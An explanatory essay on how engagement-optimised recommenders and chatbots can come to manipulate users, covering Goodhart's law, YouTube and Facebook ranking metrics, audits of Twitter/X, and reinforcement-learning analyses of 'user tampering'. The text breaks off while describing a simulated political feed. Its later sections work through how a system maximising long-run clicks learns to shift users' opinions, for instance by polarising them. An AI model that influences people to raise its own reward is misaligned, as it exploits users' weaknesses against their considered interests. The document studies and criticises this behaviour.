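# How optimising for engagement can lead recommenders, chatbots and robots to manipulate their users

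## Personalisation, measured proxies and Goodhart's law

Many everyday systems decide separately for each person what to show, say or do next. A video site picks the next clip, a chatbot words a reply, and a therapy robot chooses how to coach a patient through an exercise. Engineers usually tune such systems to something they can count, such as clicks, minutes watched, approving ratings, or how often people follow the advice. The count can go up because the system serves people better, because it exploits impulses they would rather not indulge, or because months of use have changed what they want. Engineers can't tell which from the count alone.

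### A video feed as a learning loop

YouTube's feed is a recommender, a system that chooses which items to show each user. Until 2012 it favoured videos that drew clicks. In a post to video makers that year, "Why We Focus on Watch Time", YouTube explained that this had rewarded enticing thumbnails on videos that viewers soon abandoned. The feed would now favour videos that added viewing time, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, later recalled on the company's blog that views immediately dropped by 20%.

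Each suggestion is part of a feedback loop. The system records what a viewer does, including clicks, minutes watched, likes, shares and survey answers; Goodrow put the total at more than 80 billion such signals a day. It uses these records to update a model of the viewer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version in which this model is a running summary of the person's watch history, stored as a row of numbers. Each of roughly a million videos also has a row of numbers, and the more closely a video's row matches the viewer's, the more likely the system is to pick it. The system then records whether the viewer watches or leaves.

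The ranking model in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) learned from past suggestions, with each click weighted by the minutes of viewing that followed. Suppose a video appears on 1,000 screens, 20 people click, and each watches for five minutes. The clicks then have a total weight of 100, against 980 appearances without a click. The ratio, about 0.1, is close to the average minutes of viewing per appearance. A model fitted this way predicts watch time, and the feed can rank videos by that prediction. When the model is retrained, the new data includes viewers' responses to videos the system chose, so it learns partly from behaviour it helped to produce.

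Watch time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. In 2012 YouTube wrote that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Most recommenders rely on a similar inference because, as *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) observes, they optimise what is easy to measure and improve. The usual proxies are measures of engagement, the observed use of a system, such as clicks, watch time and replies. For a robot, they may also include attention inferred from camera images. A robot or an adviser may instead optimise for compliance, which is how often a person does what the system asks or advises.

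Companies have found these stand-ins inadequate. Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", and Meta (2026) reported that when its older rules of thumb identified a Facebook video as matching a viewer's interests, surveyed viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Both companies now use survey-based predictions alongside engagement in their rankings.

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether watch time was a proxy for YouTube's goal or the goal itself. A lawyer for a young woman who had used the site since the age of six pressed Goodrow about an old company target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The jury found that the company had designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and YouTube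 appealed in July (Huamani, 2026). The case concerned what people at a company designed, but a learning system can also find harmful ways to raise its score that nobody designed.

### Policy, reward and looking ahead

Machine learning has its own words for the parts of this loop. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed; in the feed, it turns a watch history into a choice of video. A reward is the number that training makes as large as possible, such as the minutes watched after a suggestion. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise reward summed over time. The sum usually has the form

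r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the present action, r₁ the reward from the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A myopic system maximises only the immediate reward of each action, which amounts to setting γ to zero.

A myopic system, which counts only the immediate reward, can choose different videos from one trained on the discounted sum of rewards. For example, one video might hold a viewer for ten minutes before she closes the app, while another holds her for six minutes and leads her to watch two more for six minutes each. The myopic system picks the first, for a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86, or about 16, so the system trained on the sum picks that one. The reward is the same whether she kept watching because the videos were good or because she found it hard to stop.

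Trial and error is awkward when each trial means showing a video to a real person, so engineers train recommenders mostly on logs from an earlier policy. They reweight the logged responses to correct for differences between the old policy and the new one. If the old policy showed a video 1% of the time in a given situation and the new policy would show it 3% of the time, the logged response counts three times. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) extends the method by multiplying these weights across a sequence of choices and optimising the total reward over that sequence. YoutTube's engineers published a reinforcement-learning recommender in 2019, but it was only one of many systems that nominated videos for a separate model to rank. Its use is therefore weak evidence that the feed as a whole plans ahead.

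### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

A system can behave differently for different people without having a model of any of them. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that adjust to their users, sorts such systems by who starts the change and what the system stores. In customisation, the user sets the behaviour, for instance by choosing a robot's voice. In adaptation, the system reacts to its context and need not keep a lasting record of the person, as when a robot turns to face whoever is speaking. Personalisation requires a stored model of one individual, which the system infers and keeps revising, as when a robot tutor learns a child's pace and adjusts its feedback to suit.

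Andriella and colleagues treat customisation, adaptation and personalisation as regions of a continuum, and YouTube's feed includes all three. A viewer who deletes part of her watch history is customising. YouTube director Todd Beaupré said, in remarks reported by PPC Land, that time spent may matter more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where tapping is easier. To the extent that this weighting depends on the device, it is adaptation. The summary of each person's watch history is personalisation.

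The distinction matters because it shows who has control. Someone who changes a setting knows what has changed, whereas personalisation mostly relies on inferences the person never sees, without their explicit input. Personalisation also takes time. Andriella and colleagues argue that a brief encounter rarely allows more than adaptation, because building a model of an individual requires repeated contact. The personalising robot they describe follows the same loop as the feed: it observes the person, infers something about them, and changes what it does next. It uses gaze, distance, speech and facial expression instead of clicks.

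### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the problem with proxies long before recommenders existed. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For example, a measure of the money supply might rise and fall with spending for years, then stop doing so once a government uses it to try to steer the economy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who gave the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

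That slogan covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it separates four ways this happens. In what follows, G is the goal, here a video's value to the viewer, and M is the measure, here its watch time.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the measure be noisy. If M equals G plus random error, picking videos with high M also favours videos with large errors, such as those that played on after the viewer fell asleep. When G and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a video ten points above the mean on M is expected to be only five points above the mean on G. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild because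 a higher M still tends to mean a higher G.

However, the strength of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal curve. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous values of the goal, then a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. This could happen in a feed if a few videos were watched for far more hours than their worth justified. The relationship would then reverse at the top of the list, which is the part a recommender shows people.

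In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. More viewing may well go with more enjoyment among people who watch for up to an hour an evening, but at six hours a night it may go with lost sleep. Engineers could not foresee that change from data on ordinary evenings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

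Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a measure instead of only selecting by it. People who like a video tend to let the next one run, so continued viewing is a sign of liking. A feed that automatically starts the next video increases continued viewing without making people like the videos more. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone who understands the original relationship perfectly can still break it by intervening, much as a teacher who alters marks makes them useless as a measure of learning.

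Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, video makers used suggestive thumbnails. After it switched to watch time, some shortened their videos to keep a larger share of viewers to the end, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire, but they still had a motive to find one that worked.

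The four categories often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. For a feed, the useful distinction is between selecting and intervening. Noise and extreme values cause problems even if a recommender only selects videos for a viewer whose tastes stay fixed, but a recommendation is also an intervention because it acts on the viewer.

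### Choosing for a person and changing a person

A viewer might value documentaries and watch about 15 minutes of each. She might also find it hard to look away from clips of strangers quarrelling, watch them for 25 minutes at a sitting, and afterwards wish she hadn't. A feed that replaces the documentaries with these clips gains ten minutes a sitting without changing her tastes, because it shows her items that she responds to but does not value.

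Suppose the feed shows her increasingly heated political commentary for a month. She watches five minutes of these videos at the start, but by the end she watches forty and looks for more. The score has risen because she has changed in a way that makes it easier to raise.

A thought experiment separates the two cases. If the feed's present choices were shown to the viewer as she was a month ago, she would still watch the quarrels for 25 minutes, but she would turn off the commentary after five. No company can run this test on a past version of a viewer, so researchers who want to detect a preference shift (a change in what someone would choose or value) need a simulation or a comparison group.

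Logs alone cannot show whether a recommender predicted a user's taste or created it, even in a harmless case. Goodrow recounts that YouTube suggested videos by Tyler Oakley to his eldest daughter because many people who watched another channel she liked also watched Oakley, and that she became a devoted fan. Her viewing record would look much the same whether she already had the taste or the suggestions created it. People also change their tastes all the time, often to their benefit, so a change in preference is not in itself a harm.

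A system can have an incentive to bring about such changes without doing so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an incentive as existing when a behaviour would increase the reward a system receives in training. A system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or capacity, or because training stops at a policy that is merely adequate. No recommender can addict someone with a single suggestion, but one that optimises over many steps could change a person gradually. Showing that it has done so requires evidence about its users, not only an analysis of the reward.

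Manipulation is an even narrower charge, and its definition is disputed. A workable short definition is influence that works through a person's weaknesses or without their awareness, and that serves the system's objective over the person's considered interests. Carroll and colleagues give an example that would meet this definition, in which a recommender nudges people into a long video series and they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, though they have no real interest in how it ends.

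## How engagement comes apart from what users value

A viewer may watch strangers quarrel on impulse, though on reflection she would choose not to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this gap. It starts with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host means well, but the guest may either love chips or be hoping that somebody takes the bowl away. The platform designers in the model likewise want only to make users happy, but they have to infer what users want from what users do.

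### A user with two selves

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave or continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

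Kleinberg and colleagues describe content with three numbers. Its "moreishness", p, is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self. Its "span", q, is the probability that the reflective self still wants more after each item. Its value, v, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while that interest lasts. The user could have gained W by spending the same time elsewhere, so an item brings a net v − W while the reflective self is interested and a loss of W afterwards.

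A visit falls into two stages. During the first, the user wants to be there, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. During the second, she has had enough but stays for as long as each new item hooks her, which adds p/(1 − p) items. Adding the stages together gives

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the visit longer and worth less. The platform can measure the length of the visit, but not its value.

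Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, and nothing triggers the impulsive self. The user then sees five items, each with a net value of 2, for a total of 10. The table shows what happens when engineers change the content.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
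| Harder to put down | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.91 | 0.8 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

Three of these changes double the average visit from five items to ten, so average session length can't distinguish between them, even though one doubles the value to the user and the other two halve it. The padded content harms the user even though impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that, in their model, the most engaging content differs from the most valuable only if it is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

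The last row shows the most engaging content this user will tolerate. If p rises any further, a visit does her more harm than good, and her reflective self stops opening the app. Engineers who raised p in small steps would see engagement climb from 5 to 15 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden stop to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

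### When time spent is a good guide

Moreish content may also be better content, so it isn't always bad for the user. Suppose that v = 3 + p and the other numbers stay the same. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, visits lengthen from five items to about six, and the net value of a visit rises from 10 to about 11.5. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to value. Beyond it, visits keep getting longer while their value falls, until at a p of about 0.94 the user sees nearly 20 items and gains nothing overall.

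Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which maximising engagement is safe throughout. No content may be very moreish, and all of it must have roughly the same value per item. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, then a platform that maximises engagement costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of a visit with the content that would be best for her. With α and β both at 0.1, v₀ at 3 and T at five items, she loses at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of content salad, as opposed to junk food. A host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl.

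The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. It also assumes that she correctly estimates what a visit is worth to her, which limits the harm because she never opens the app at an expected loss. Someone who keeps underestimating how long she will stay could end up worse off than any user in the table. The model also can't show whether a given platform is serving salad or junk food. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are and checking whether the answers rise or fall with engagement.

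### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological set served as the baseline because it reflects the user's own choice of accounts. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

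The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological set), and by 0.75 among political tweets. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers of the ranked tweets felt more of every emotion the survey asked about: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The team had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

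When asked which tweets they wanted to see, users rated the ranked ones slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. These results support the common criticism that engagement ranking fills feeds with things people don't want to see, but only for politics, and even there the effect is modest. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the site, but Milli and colleagues found that users wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones.

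Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets, which makes the result on anger fairly secure. The result on what users wanted is less secure, because Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall, and their audit covered only one point in time. Rating twenty tweets in a row also differs from scrolling past them.

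### YouTube's changes of metric

Companies knew about gaps between engagement and what users value long before outsiders measured them, and they responded by changing the metrics they used. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which explained the move from clicks to watch time, compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. Goodrow later gave the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another and finds only other fans talking about the match in their bedrooms.

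Optimising for watch time instead of clicks gave long videos a potential advantage. Pew Research Center (2018) ran about 174,000 "random walks" through YouTube, each starting at a video from a popular English-language channel and following four successive recommendations. The videos became progressively longer and more popular. This is consistent with a system that rewards watch time, but Pew's software chose at random among the listed recommendations, so the result describes what YouTube recommended rather than what people watched.

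Watch time also doesn't measure whether viewers think their time was well spent. Goodrow admitted to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To address this problem, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. A model trained on the replies predicts how everyone else would rate what they watch, and engineers hold back some replies to check its accuracy.

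Star ratings measure satisfaction, and falsehoods can satisfy people. Goodrow gave the example of a viewer who is very happy with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore also has human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and harm. It trains a model on their ratings and demotes videos that the model classes as "borderline". After these demotions began in 2019, the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

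Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. Flat-earth videos also drew far fewer views on average than other videos. These figures suggest that, on average, sensational videos did not keep people watching, contrary to a popular account of why YouTube promoted them in these years. But the figures are the company's own, from a post defending its record, and an average can hide a minority who watch a great deal of such material. A personalised feed could find those people. The Mozilla Foundation also doubts that satisfaction has displaced engagement at YouTube. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, by Goodrow's account, the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer.

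### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's own posts show that it looked at more than engagement before its best-known change of metric in 2018, contrary to the usual account. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) described ranking viral posts, including hoaxes, lower when enough people said they would rather see something else. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, by Facebook engineers Zhang and Chen (2016), described a panel of more than a thousand people who rated their feeds every day. Facebook also surveyed tens of thousands of others daily, asking them to rate individual stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them.

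In late 2017 Facebook was worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, a decline that Metz reported from internal charts in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked documents, found that the change was also motivated by staff fears that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

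The internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text. It also applied multipliers that depended on how close the people were. Without the multipliers, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would score 100. A provocative post with ten likes and ten long, furious comments would score 310, because the formula gave hostile comments as many points as kind ones.

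The change did some of what its designers wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, while comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook daily mostly improved. One memo found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Facebook therefore made the change to increase engagement, but not to keep people scrolling for longer.

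However, in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, which the new formula weighted heavily. Publishers and politicians also adapted, as YouTube's video makers had, which is another example of adversarial Goodhart. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

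The evidence for these effects is uneven. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a reason to blame the algorithm, and the parties were explaining their own conduct. Many of the leaked papers are just employees' posts and comment threads, as Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautions, and some of those employees knew little about what they were discussing. The user surveys and the August tests are stronger evidence because Facebook was measuring its own product.

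Facebook gave all the emoji reactions, including "love" and "haha", five times the value of a like, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Accounts of the episode often mention only the angry reaction. The extra weight began in 2017, before the MSI announcement. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, which reprinted part of the same report. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and saw no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog note on the reporting. If so, the extra weight for anger had not been increasing engagement, which was its intended purpose.

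Facebook was slower to remove points that did seem to raise its metric. One part of the formula favoured posts that the system expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for civic and health topics, after early tests showed that doing so curbed false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo. Meanwhile, the company had returned to surveying users, and from 2019 it used their answers to "Is this post worth your time?" in ranking, according to Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021).

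### Whether behaviour reveals value better than surveys do

Many economists would distrust that remedy because they generally put more faith in what people choose (revealed preferences) than in what people say they want (stated preferences). Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

Some evidence from social media supports this view. *Compass* (2026), a paper on giving users more say over their feeds, acknowledges that few people build a custom feed even on platforms that let them. An internal Facebook presentation from 2018, quoted by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, called the evidence for ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal", since usage drops at once when engineers switch ranking off. Users' considered answers about what they want are also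 biased. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

None of this shows that engagement is the better guide to what users value. People may dislike their feed and still decline to build one from scratch, because that takes effort and gives up the benefits of personalisation. Switching off ranking compares a ranked feed with an unranked one, which gives little evidence about which ranking is best. Milli and colleagues' result on political tweets is more direct evidence against the economists' view, but it measures what users value by their survey answers, which the sceptic distrusts.

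A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), partly avoids this problem by comparing several kinds of behaviour. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal success. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. They compared each user's ranking of values with the values common in those posts, and with the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post.

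People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed and −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted, on a scale from −1 to 1. The misalignment was mostly among Democrats, whose correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.23. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive in a replication.

The posts that people liked and reposted also tended to fit their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. Replies showed almost no correlation with stated values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts she dislikes may cause the algorithm to show her more of them. The evidence for this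 is still limited, because replies made up under 7% of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people, and the study did not test cause and effect.

It is hard to attribute the whole gap to people flattering themselves when they list their values in surveys. Following, liking and reposting are behaviour too, and they agree with the stated values far better than replying does. Which behaviour a platform counts therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it counts behaviour or survey answers.

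In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young Americans curated news feeds for imagined people with given values. Afterwards, they said engagement metrics persist because of platforms' business incentives, not because of what users value. This is evidence of what users believe about platforms, but the exercise did not test the participants' own habits.

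Behaviour over months may be more informative than behaviour within one session. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that adding survey predictions to a ranking can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, which is a reason to take retention more seriously than minutes spent. But a return visit reveals little about how much the user gains. In the table above, the user who gains 10 from each visit and the user who gains 5 and stays twice as long both come back.

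## How planning ahead rewards a system for changing its user

The user in the two-selves model has fixed tastes, so engineers can raise her engagement only by changing the content. A system trained to raise engagement over many steps can also do so by changing what users want.

Suppose a feed makes ten recommendations to one person. Each time, it shows either a broad item, such as a general news story, or a narrow one, such as a video about a conspiracy theory. She clicks on broad items with a probability of 0.5, however many she has seen. Her chance of clicking on a narrow item starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 with each one she sees, up to 0.9. The table gives the running total of expected clicks. Its last column shows what the total for narrow items would have been if her tastes had stayed the same.

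| Recommendations so far | Always broad | Always narrow | Always narrow, by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

A myopic system always picks the broad item, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. The two strategies tie after five recommendations, but over ten the narrow items get 6.9 clicks and the broad items get 5.0. Changing her tastes therefore increases total reward only if the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, is longer than five. Lowering the discount factor has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. Over ten steps, the narrow items still have the higher discounted total at γ = 0.9 (4.1 against 3.3), but the lower one at γ = 0.5 (0.8 against 1.0).

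If the narrow items were opera recordings, many people would say the feed had helped her develop a taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a starker example. Showing a man conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, but it also makes him a believer, so each later showing scores 100. Two showings add up to zero, and over any longer horizon the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them. A different story with the same scores can make the influence look desirable, so the scores alone can't determine whether the system should serve the man as he was or as he became.

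Carroll and colleagues call this way of scoring "real-time reward", because it scores each step by the person's judgement at that moment. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect use it, since a click always comes from the user as she is at the time. Under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the person. A short horizon doesn't rule this out, because it can favour influence that raises reward quickly. For example, an infuriating post might double tonight's replies but drive the user away next month, and only a system that counts next month's engagement would be rewarded for withholding it.

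### Recommendation as a decision process

Engineers who want a recommender to plan ahead usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. A state is what the system has on record, such as the items it has recently shown and which of them the user clicked. An action is a choice of what to show next. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and action. The reward is typically 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and γ discounts later rewards as before.

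In the example of broad and narrow items, the state can simply be the number of narrow items so far and the number of steps left. Q-learning, a common training method, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards. The correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

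where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With ten steps to go and no discounting, a narrow item has a value of 6.9. A broad item has a value of 6.5, which is 0.5 for now plus 6.0 for nine narrow items afterwards. The system therefore starts with the item she is less likely to click on.

This framework does not distinguish changes in the user from other changes in the system's environment. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system must implicitly model how its environment changes, including how users' preferences shift, to maximise its reward.

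### The path through the user's opinions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already suggested that a recommender might learn to make its users more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) formally defines this idea and tests it in a simulation. A conference version followed in 2023.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate model of the feed must therefore include the user's actual opinions and interests, which the system never observes directly.

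Evans and Kasirzadeh then draw a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else. An arrow runs from the recorded state to the recommendation, because the system chooses on the basis of its records. Arrows from the recommendation and from the user's hidden opinions meet at the next recorded state, because both affect whether she clicks. The recorded states determine the reward. One more arrow runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions at the following step, because what people read can change what they think. This arrow creates a path:

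recommendation → her opinions afterwards → her response to the next recommendation → reward

A system that uses this path raises its reward by changing the user's opinions. Engineers intend the system to earn its reward through the other paths, which pass only through recorded states.

The path shows that such influence is possible, but not which changes in opinion, if any, would bring the system more reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore call user tampering "learnable" only if changing the user's opinions in some direction would increase the system's expected reward. Even then, a given system may never learn to tamper.

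They say that a system "exploits" user tampering if it has learned a policy that depends on its power to change opinions. The test is to compare that policy with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on what users think. If the two would act differently in at least one state, the system exploits user tampering. The feed in the earlier example learns to show narrow items. If the chance of a click on a narrow item had stayed at 0.3, it would have learned to show only broad ones, so it meets the definition.

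Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition covers influence that a system uses to raise its reward, so harmless policies can meet it too. A music service might learn to vary its playlists because listeners lose interest in songs they hear too often. That policy depends on the service's effect on its listeners, but few of them would object. Evans and Kasirzadeh give the more ambiguous example of a feed that promotes a singer to people who have shown no interest in her, because some will become fans and click on every later post about her. Calling such influence manipulation requires a further argument about the user's interests.

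### Why the reward function is not at fault

Although the user's reaction determines whether the system earns reward, Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that a system that changes its user is tampering with the transitions, not the reward. In reward tampering, a system interferes with how outcomes are converted into reward, for example by altering its own estimate of what its designers want it to score. In the feed, a click earns 1 point both before and after the user changes. The change makes clicks more likely, and click probabilities are part of the transition function.

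An engineer who checks the reward code of such a feed will therefore find it working as designed. Some proposed remedies for reward tampering also fail here, because they require that the quantity being protected (here, the user's opinions) has no direct effect on the next recorded state. A recommender that plans ahead can't meet that condition, because it needs a record of the user's responses, which depend on her opinions.

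Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that user tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for any recommender built entirely on reinforcement learning and rewarded for engagement. Engineers could avoid it by giving up long-term planning, which would remove the reason for using reinforcement learning, or by rewarding something other than observable engagement, which Evans and Kasirzadeh think no commercial platform would accept. They go further and call such a recommender either unsafe or almost certainly unviable commercially. The causal argument alone doesn't justify calling it unsafe, because a learnable behaviour may never appear.

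### A simulated political feed

To see whether it would appear, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They trained it on five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
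| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Opposing content polarises the left-wing and right-wing users. Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Every click probability is capped at 0.75, so that nobody clicks on everything from their own side.

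The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked on. It gets 1 point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so clicks at the end of the session count almost as much as clicks at the beginning. Evans and Kasirzadeh trained it by Q-learning, with a randomly chosen user in each session, and then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each type of user.

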